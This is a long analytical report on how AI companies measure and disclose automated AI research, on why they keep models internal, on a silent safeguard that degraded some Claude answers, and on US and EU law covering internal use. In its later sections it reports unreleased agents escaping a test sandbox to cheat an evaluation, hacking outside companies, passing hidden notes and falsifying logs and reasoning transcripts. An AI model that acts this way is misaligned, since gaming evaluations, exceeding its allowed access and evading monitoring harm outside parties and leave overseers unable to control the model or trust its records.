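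On the same day as the post, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a much more worried essay. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and the companies' own safety frameworks would become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. He also argued that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because it relies on building more powerful AI to protect against the dangers of powerful AI.

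In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because early tests suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these chips, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. A government that tracked only a restricted model would have seen a sharp slowdown even though OpenAI's total use of chips for reinforcement learning had barely changed.

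### How one company could report a large speed-up or none

The companies' accounts could differ even if both are honest. If a company's researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, each researcher gets through work about 1.8 times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, software then improves about 1.4 times as fast if the supply of chips stays fixed. If software accounts for half of all progress in capability, and growth in training compute supplies the other half at its old rate, the company's AI models improve about 1.2 times as fast. If ideas are slightly harder to find, that figure could fall to 1.1.

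The company could then truthfully announce that coding was ten times faster, or that its researchers were 80% more productive. It could also truthfully report no significant acceleration, since a speedup of 10% or 20% is hard to distinguish from noise on a capability index. OpenAI expects such a gap, and wrote that the overall pace of progress probably would not increase as fast as its figures for agent use. Capability scores also lag behind changes in research, because a better research process affects them only after the company has used it to train a model.

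The starting date can matter as much as the measure. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, so a company that compares 2026 with 2023 could find that the pace of progress has nearly doubled, while one whose records start in the summer of 2024 could find a straight line. If Google DeepMind's trend begins after the acceleration, its "steady" rate may already be much faster than the rate of a few years ago.

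The choice of tests also affects whether progress appears to accelerate. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration was an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may explain why progress there did not speed up.

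The table compares the main measure of progress or activity for each company.

| Company | Measure | Period | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Up to October 2026 | How capable its models are | Steady rise, with Argon above the trend |
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday | January to mid-August 2026 | How long agents run | Below 1 before June, then 3.1 |
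| Anthropic | METR's analysis of the company's capability index | After October 2025, compared with the preceding 19 months | How capable its models are on tasks that are easy to grade | Rising 1.9 times as fast |

OpenAI's figure measures an input to research, while Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's measure its output, so a threefold rise at OpenAI does not conflict with a steady index at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind and Anthropic do disagree, because both used capability indices and got different results.

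The companies may in fact be progressing at different rates. They have different models, computing power and ways of working, and Google may have started automating later. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by the time of the article. It also cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code. This could mean that Google's own coding tools had fallen behind, but it is weak evidence of slower research, because those employees would benefit from Claude too.

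### What public evidence adds

Public research gives some support to Google DeepMind's cautious reading. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined the history of records in several fields. Two of the series track how efficiently people can train small models, one for language (nanoGPT) and one for images (CIFAR-10). Language models contributed to recent records in both, but neither shows a clear change in slope like those in mathematics and software vulnerability discovery. The researchers found this puzzling because earlier work had suggested that AI was already good at such optimisation problems.

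Those contests involve small models and problems people have worked on for years, so they may leave less room for improvement than a frontier company's training methods do. They still show that AI can take part in research without visibly speeding it up.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They chose a recent paper by human researchers that introduced a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Recent frontier models that had never seen the paper tried to invent an equally good technique. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gains, even after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

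This is early evidence from a single technique, and a company's internal agents may be stronger and have far more chips. But it fits all three companies' reports that AI does much of the coding and monitoring while people supply most of the direction. It also makes it less likely that Google DeepMind is hiding a fully automated research process, though it is little help in judging whether the company understated a moderate speed-up.

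### Reasons to say less and reasons to say more

A company that reports a large acceleration invites stricter rules, might frighten the public, and may have to act under its own policies. Google DeepMind published its October finding in a chapter on loss of control, next to the tests it uses to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Reporting rapid acceleration there could have led to costly new safeguards.

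Google has more to lose from this kind of attention than a company that makes only AI models, because a political backlash could hurt its search, advertising and cloud businesses too. It also needs a dramatic story less to raise money. These two facts might explain the restrained tone of its safety report, but no public document shows that Google chose its wording for those reasons.

The incentives to emphasise acceleration are just as strong, because Anthropic's rivals also want to attract investors and researchers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom" and notes that Anthropic was about to list its shares with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Huxiu accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman of talking to investors about a messiah and to Congress about Lucifer.

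OpenAI also benefits commercially when readers find its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays impressive, because it sells the kind of agents whose internal use it measures. *The work now within reach*, a post about what customers can achieve with better models, repeats the figure and explains that subscriptions and usage-based prices let customers spend more as they find more value. OpenAI has therefore used a statistic in its marketing that it originally published to inform democratic debate. This does not make the statistic wrong or the original purpose insincere.

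A company that speaks early can also influence the rules. If a government adopts OpenAI's proposal for public tracking, officials may well start from the measures OpenAI has already published, and rivals would have to adapt to them. The rule's usefulness would depend on whether its measures captured progress, no matter who suggested them.

Motives of this kind can explain almost any statement after the fact. Readers could suspect Google DeepMind of avoiding regulation if it reports no acceleration, and of courting investors if it reports some. Statements that go against a company's interest are more informative. OpenAI admitted that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and reported that its agents often need help with longer tasks. Both admissions make its progress sound less impressive, and the first also gives regulators a reason to intervene.

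### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

Speaking openly can also expose companies to lawsuits. On 12 November, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

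A warning can help the plaintiffs in such a case because it suggests that a company knew of a danger and carried on. The companies can reply that they gave the warnings to reduce the danger, and that believing in a future risk does not prove that their current conduct is unlawful. Even if they win, they will have spent time and money on a case that used their warnings as evidence against them. Their lawyers now have a concrete reason to advise executives to say less about RSI.

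That advice would offer only limited protection. The plaintiffs sued Google even though it had reported no significant acceleration a month earlier. Silence could also look worse than a warning if a model later caused serious harm and internal documents showed that the company had expected it. Kavukcuoglu still credited RSI in an interview published 17 days after the suit, which suggests that Google DeepMind either saw enough benefit in the remark to accept the risk or did not think it risky.

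If the suit does make executives more guarded, governments will lose information that they now get without requiring it. A legal duty to report could partly solve this. A company would attract less blame for disclosing an acceleration if its rivals had to disclose theirs on the same terms, and it could no longer lower its legal risk by choosing not to measure the acceleration.

### Telling a motive from a real difference

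The motives in this table are all inferences. The last column lists evidence that could show whether a statement reflects real progress or mainly the company's interests.

| Company | Statement | Possible motive | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, October | No significant end-to-end acceleration | To avoid new safeguards, stricter rules and public alarm | Index scores for models built after Argon, with the growth in training and research compute |
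| Google DeepMind, November | RSI was a major factor in recent gains | To reassure investors and recruits that it is keeping up with rivals | A trial in which some teams work without the newest agents |
| OpenAI | Agents work 3.1 days for every human workday, and companies should have to track RSI | To sell agents and shape the rules | Whether it keeps publishing the same measures when they flatten or fall |
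| Anthropic | AI is making its models improve much faster | To attract investors and win support for rules that suit it | An outside rerun of its index on unreleased models |

The trial without the newest agents would test most directly what AI contributes, but it would take months and slow a company's progress. Comparing the companies' indices would be easier. One evaluator could run the same tests on the best internal models of all three companies, and date each model as METR did. If Google DeepMind's scores still rose steadily while Anthropic's bent upwards, the companies would really be progressing differently. If both bent upwards, Google DeepMind's October finding was either out of date or too cautious. The evaluator would need access to unreleased models, which each company can currently refuse.

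## Models and research methods that companies keep to themselves

AI companies decide who may use a model and when, so they can turn outside evaluators away. A company can keep a model for its staff, offer it to selected customers, sell a version with some abilities blocked, or sell it without special limits. It decides separately whether to share its research methods, since customers can use a model without learning how the company trained it.

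### Early warnings about internal use

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could, and that hardly any rules governed this. Apollo was most concerned that a company might lose control of the resulting systems if it let a model with unintended goals do its AI research, or that it might gain enormous power from its internal models without anyone outside noticing.

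Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The sample is small, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. But the forecast about secrecy doesn't depend on explosive growth, because a private model can give a company an advantage even if progress stays steady.

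Outsiders still knew little a year later. In October 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article, covered a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI. TIME called the report "a rare look" at that work. Both companies had published figures on it the month before, but only on what they had chosen to measure and disclose.

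### How rivals copy a released model

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without seeing how it works. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. For example, it could ask for solutions to 100,000 programming problems, discard the solutions that fail tests and train on the rest. This is much cheaper than developing the same skill from scratch, because the stronger model already produces good answers.

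Written-out reasoning is even more useful to an imitator because it shows the steps as well as the result. *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic sealed Claude's reasoning in October to prevent distillation. Keeping the whole model internal is a more complete defence, because rivals then have no way to query it.

This defence against distillation benefits the public when the imitator is careless or malicious, since a copy may have the original's hacking skills without its safeguards. IFP recommends that US agencies help companies counter distillation. But the defence also holds back responsible competitors, and the spread of AI abilities could help stop a single company from becoming too powerful. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives outside researchers less evidence of how it reached an answer.

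### Why methods are worth hiding

Anthropic explained the value of its methods to investors in a video for its share offering, which Willison (2026) transcribed on his blog. In it, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", improvements that let the same chips do more. A fourfold multiplier could cut the computing power needed to train a model from 100 units to 25, or let the company use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers compound, so a further twofold improvement would raise the total to eightfold.

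According to the video, these multipliers "create a competitive advantage for us that's hard to replicate". The advantage lasts only while rivals lack the multipliers. If Anthropic published a fourfold multiplier, a competitor with the same number of chips could use it too, and Anthropic would lose that part of its lead.

Keeping a method secret can serve the public if releasing it would speed up a dangerous race. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's evidence. But almost any commercially valuable training method would speed up a race, so the same argument could justify hiding nearly all of them. The argument is much weaker for methods that make models safer, because the public benefits when every company uses them.

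Anthropic and OpenAI also sought control over what their outside evaluators publish, according to a Reuters report cited in Linford (2026), *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*. Around the same time, both companies were telling British lawmakers that AI rules should be binding. If a binding rule required outside testing but let companies control what evaluators publish, the public might learn very little from the tests.

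### Chips, testing and legal duties

AI companies have too few chips and must divide them between customers and their own research. A model that only staff use needs far less computing power than one that serves millions of people, so keeping a model internal leaves more for experiments. Serving customers brings in money now, but research can be the better investment because a more efficient training method reduces the computing power needed for every later training run.

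A company's own demand for computation can grow quickly. OpenAI's median researcher used roughly $150 worth of agent computation a day in early July 2026 and about $600 by late August. Willison suspects the jump began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Using more chips for research helps the public only if the research leads to better products or safer models. IFP proposes that the government respond to a dangerous acceleration by encouraging companies to move resources out of the riskiest research. If automated research crossed a risk threshold, companies would be encouraged to shift chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or improving safety. Customers would benefit immediately, and the feedback loop would have fewer chips.

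Releasing a model also creates work, because the company has to test it and document it for outsiders. Some legal duties begin only at release, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines how far the European Union's main AI law applies to models that a company uses internally. A company that keeps a model to itself can postpone much of this work.

Delaying a model's release is good for the public if the company uses the time for testing, but not if staff rely on the untested model in the meantime. Alan Chan, lead author of the September paper on an intelligence explosion, told reporters that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune, 2026).

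### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Preventing misuse is the reason for secrecy that most clearly serves the public. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access because it considered the model too dangerous for general use. The model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. It found a flaw that human experts had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be exceptionally secure.

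Both attackers and defenders can use such a tool, but if defenders get it first, they can repair flaws before criminals find them. A few weeks after the launch, US banks were rushing to make such repairs, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams by David Krueger, a computer scientist who took part in the interview study.

The head start that a restricted release gives defenders may be short. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Mythos was an unusually large advance, so open models may take longer to match it, but defenders are still likely to gain months rather than years.

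Krueger mainly objects that the limits applied to the public but not to Anthropic. He thinks Mythos Preview's hacking skills are less dangerous than Anthropic's plan to use it to build the next model, which would then help build the one after that. Krueger is an advocate who founded a nonprofit that warns about AI risks and wants an indefinite global pause. But Anthropic's own account supports his objection, because its researchers were already using Mythos Preview before the launch.

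The investor video gives a later example of what Anthropic gains from such a model. In the past, getting Claude to run on a new family of chips took dozens of engineers several months. Mythos got it running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help. Few outsiders could use Mythos, but it let Anthropic draw on another supply of scarce chips.

By November, Anthropic was offering two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement. The public therefore gets most of the model's benefits with less risk of misuse, but Anthropic decides which organisations qualify for Mythos 5.2.

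### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A limit on Claude's help with AI research caused much more controversy. In June 2026, Anthropic published a 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describing the models' abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with some frontier AI research, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

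Unlike Anthropic's safeguards for hacking, biology and chemistry, this one was not visible to users when it took effect. The system card listed several ways to weaken an answer. Anthropic could change the request before the model processed it, use a steering vector to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or alter the model's behaviour with a small amount of extra training. Users would still get an answer from Fable 5, but could not tell whether it had been weakened.

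Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken roughly 30% or more of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that build AI are likely to be heavy users.

Anthropic may have hidden the safeguard to make it harder to avoid, because rivals who see a refusal can tell which requests to reword. But hiding it also made the model harder for honest users to trust. A university researcher whose training code ran badly could not rule out that the safeguard had made Fable 5 degrade it. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

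Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued that a company that wants to slow recursive self-improvement (RSI) should stop using its own top model for frontier research but let everyone else use it. He said that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power.

The first part of this argument is wrong, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one, which would move the frontier. Howard would rather open recursive self-improvement up to everyone and doesn't want to slow it. But he did identify an inconsistency in Anthropic's policy, since the company was worried about models that speed up AI development yet left itself free to use its best model for that purpose.

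The policy makes more sense if Anthropic is a safer developer than the customers it was trying to stop. The system card partly relied on this idea when it said the safeguard would avoid helping those "most willing to violate" Anthropic's terms. Anthropic may be safer than some of these customers, but it has an obvious interest in believing that it is.

Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread protest from researchers, who could protest because Anthropic had disclosed it. Outsiders would have struggled to detect a hidden change to three requests in 10,000, so a company that did not disclose such a safeguard could probably have kept it in place for a long time.

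A hidden safeguard can also make it hard to measure the gap between what a company's staff and its customers can do with its models. Both groups could be using the same model but getting different amounts of help with AI research. A benchmark would not show the difference unless its questions triggered the safeguard.

### How a three-month gap grows

The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one can widen even if the company waits no longer than before to release its models. Suppose a company always releases a model three months after its staff start using it. Its best internal model improves by one point a month on a capability index until 1 January, and by two points a month after that. The gap then grows from three points on 1 January to six points on 1 April.

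| Date | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | 97 | 3 points |
| 1 April | 106 | 100 | 6 points |
| 1 July | 112 | 106 | 6 points |

At first, the company's staff are three months of progress ahead of the public. By April, they are ahead by as much progress as used to take six months. If the length of task that models can complete used to double every four months, and the best public model can handle a 12-hour task, the best internal model could handle a task of about 20 hours at the old pace, or about 34 hours at the doubled pace.

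Outsiders also find out late. Between January and April, the best public model still improves by one point a month, because it was built before the change. Someone looking only at public models would see no acceleration during those three months.

If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the range METR considers plausible, a three-month delay would equal about four to nine months of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubled, a company would have to release its models after six weeks instead of three months to keep the gap at its original size. Safety testing makes this difficult, since stronger models may need more of it. If testing stretched the delay to six months at the doubled pace, the gap would grow to a year of progress at the old pace.

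The same delay affects comparisons between companies. The AI Security Institute measured how far open models trail closed models already on sale. If developers had used those closed models internally for three months before release, the open models would trail the best internal ones by seven to ten months.

### Pressure to release

Companies have several reasons to release their models. The strongest is revenue, because customers help pay for the chips used for research. A company could sell an older model and keep the newest for its staff, but this becomes risky when rivals release something better. If open models catch up within four to seven months in fields beyond hacking, then by the time a company has held a model back for half a year, customers may already be able to get something similar for free.

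Customers also find faults and uses that staff miss. Staff use models largely for programming and research, so they learn little about how a model handles a hospital's records or a teenager's questions. Customer feedback is valuable for products but less important for RSI, because a model can test training code without customers.

The need to recruit researchers gives companies reasons both to share their work and to keep it internal. Many researchers want to publish their work and see people use it, and they may avoid a company that keeps everything secret. But a model that nobody else has can attract researchers who want the best tools.

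These pressures seem to have led OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra quickly. If Willison is right about when the company's staff got access, the release came no more than about six weeks later. Anthropic's August risk report covers a model that the company never intends to release, despite these pressures.

They also do much less to make companies share their methods. Customers care how well a model works and rarely need to know how the company trained it. A company can therefore release every model promptly and still keep secret the discoveries that would let others build similar ones.

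Companies could also become more secretive as models get better at research. In its investor video, Anthropic predicts that Claude will eventually discover compute multipliers "entirely by itself". If that happens, a chip used for research could become worth much more to the company than one used to serve customers.

### The debate over internal-only models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Its article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training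 to stop.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The article is better evidence that this debate is taking place than of how many employees support each side.

Events earlier in 2026 support Anthropic's point. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased models. According to Gioino, they had escaped a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation, had broken into a second company, and had been passing notes to one another for months. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag the agents' behavior. Anthropic's Claude models also hacked three companies, during tests that ran without the safety monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions.

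Companies sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do at its worst, so these tests were riskier than ordinary office use. In August, for example, Anthropic's software was checking every action by agents on the company's busiest internal platform. But the incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before they can use it. The incidents also led Chan to suggest that the safety evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which they have used the model.

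Investigators can also struggle to establish afterwards what an internal model did. Sam Manning, a co-author of Chan's, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide evidence of their actions and alter their reasoning transcripts. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, is also paying attention to the period before release. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute wants to develop better technical practices with companies but does not seek to make them compulsory.

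A further risk of self-improvement is that a fault in an internal model could affect its successors before customers have used any of the models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, each generation of AI has more influence on the next as AI systems do more of the research.

An internal-only policy would reduce misuse by customers, but the company could keep using its models to develop better ones. Outsiders could not examine a finished product, and the company would lose the revenue from selling it. A stricter policy would also bar staff from using the model to build its successor. Researchers could still study the model in a secure environment to learn how to make later models safer, but the company would give up the research advantage that makes an internal model so valuable.

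## State and European law on models used only inside a company

Some legal duties begin only when a company releases a model, but two American states have passed laws that explicitly cover internal use. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal use, but this is unsettled. All three laws address the risk of a model causing serious harm, but none requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its models are improving.

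### What California and New York require

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it can apply before the company has anything to release. Most of the duties that matter for internal use apply only to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments when it "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company does not have to publish this report for a model that only its staff use.

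Other duties do apply to internal models. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

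The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the word "extensively" is not defined. A company could argue that a model with twenty human users is not in extensive use, even if they run thousands of agents with it. This is a serious weakness for automated research, where a few people may direct a very large amount of work.

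The three-month schedule is also slow. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If a company files a summary every 13 weeks and uses a model internally for six, there is a slightly better than even chance that no summary falls due in that time. The paper recommends a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would solve this problem.

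New York's law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same definitions and nearly the same list of framework topics. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if they are still investigating. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies must also send the office quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

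Large developers must also register with that office, giving their owners and contact details, but they need not list their internal models. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it could exclude a model kept entirely within a company's California offices.

The two states also have different rules on sharing the summaries. New York's office can pass them to other government bodies. California's law lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports with the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-risk summaries. Federal officials might therefore learn about an incident in California without seeing the company's earlier assessment of the danger.

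### Whether European law covers a model that nobody else can use

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, are presumed to pose "systemic risk" and carry extra duties. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, it is an open question whether these duties apply to a model used only inside the company.

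The best argument that the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company is that the Act applies to AI systems put "into service" as well as those put on the market, and its definition of putting into service includes a company's own use. But the definition covers only AI systems, meaning applications built around a model, and only use within the Union. An American company whose staff used a model only in San Francisco could argue that it met neither condition. A regulator might reply that the Act also covers systems whose output people use in the Union.

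Two exemptions make the question harder. One covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The other covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company would struggle to claim the second exemption for a model that it also used to write code for its products, or later sold, but would have a better claim for one that did only AI research. The second exemption could therefore cover the kind of model that matters most for RSI.

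Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of those risks, and is the only one of the three sets of rules to mention automated research. But Kwon and Casper find that it requires detailed assessments only when a company releases a model. For internal models, the code accepts high-level policy documents and lets the company decide which changes are significant enough to require a new assessment.

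The table compares the rules as they apply to internal use.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that have started training a model with over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
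| Duties before release | Yes | Yes | Unsettled under the Act; yes for companies that sign the code |
| What the company must assess | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Systemic risk, including from a model's ability to automate AI research |
| Regular reports on internal use | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | High-level policy documents |
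| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Department of Financial Services, in confidence | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

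### What companies do not have to measure

Governments that wanted to detect an intelligence explosion early would need to know how much research AI does, how quickly capabilities are improving and how far companies' internal models are ahead of their released ones. None of these is among the ten topics that each state requires a safety framework to cover. The European code requires signatories to consider whether a model could automate research, which is different from measuring how much of a company's research the model already does.

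Suppose a company's models go from leading 1% of its research to leading 26% in five months, as Anthropic's did, while its pace of progress doubles. The company would have to tell either state about these changes only if it had assessed them as part of a catastrophic risk. Even then, it could send a summary without the underlying data. Both states also forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a misleading figure for acceleration would break that rule only if it affected the company's account of the risk.

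A company could take on a stronger duty by setting a threshold for automated research in its published framework and saying what it will do on reaching it, because SB 53 would make that promise enforceable. SB 53 does not enforce promises made only in a separate voluntary policy. The company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore raise a threshold shortly before crossing it, although the public would find out.

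Faster research could also weaken the laws' definition of a frontier model. IFP says that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes slightly more than 10^26 operations to train today, a company could match it a year later with about a tenth as many, well below both states' thresholds. The strongest models will probably stay above the thresholds, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to build better models, but a smaller model designed for internal research might fall below them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

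IFP recommends that companies voluntarily publish figures on research automation and the gap between their internal and released models, and that Congress require public disclosure mainly about how companies manage risk. This approach avoids writing immature measures into law, but it leaves the most useful figures under the control of companies that may stop publishing them when they become awkward. Confidential reporting to a government could be a compromise, since officials would get the figures without competitors seeing them.

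### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI models that escaped a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

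The day before its announcement, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped confinement and posted material online, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The public learned of both incidents because companies chose to disclose them.

IFP says that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. New York's law was not yet in force, but it uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's, so the same test applies to both. The definition has four parts:

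- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported a death or injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the last part could plausibly apply. That part excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording is narrower, because it covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

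The agents' secret notes and falsified activity logs are evidence of deception. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated both. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board that held the notes, and 700 joined the attack. It is less clear whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents attacked another company without human direction, which is one of the dangers the law describes, but they were trying to get the answers to a test.

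A state official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings later that month. The state's reading supports IFP's claim in practice, although the law's text is more open to dispute than IFP suggests. The Office of Emergency Services later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

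IFP is clearly right if "disclosure" means telling the public. Even if the attack had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have reported it to the state in confidence. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 it will publish only anonymised annual totals. A later summary of internal risks might have mentioned the attack, but the summary would also have been confidential.

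The five-day deadline that Europe's code sets for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better. Whether it applied to the unreleased model depends on what the Act covers, which is unsettled.

OpenAI could still face a penalty under SB 53. The law lets California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, seek one if a large developer broke its own safety framework or misled the public about following it, whether or not the developer had to report an incident. Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, but there is no public finding that OpenAI did either of these things.

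Like METR's work at Anthropic, the outside investigation depended on the company's permission. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A reporting duty would not necessarily have filled these gaps, since SB 53 requires only a short description of an incident and the reason it qualifies for reporting.

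In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). As with Anthropic's proposals for regulation, the request could serve OpenAI's commercial interests and still be a good idea. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover similar intrusions that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed.

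### When an employee can raise the alarm

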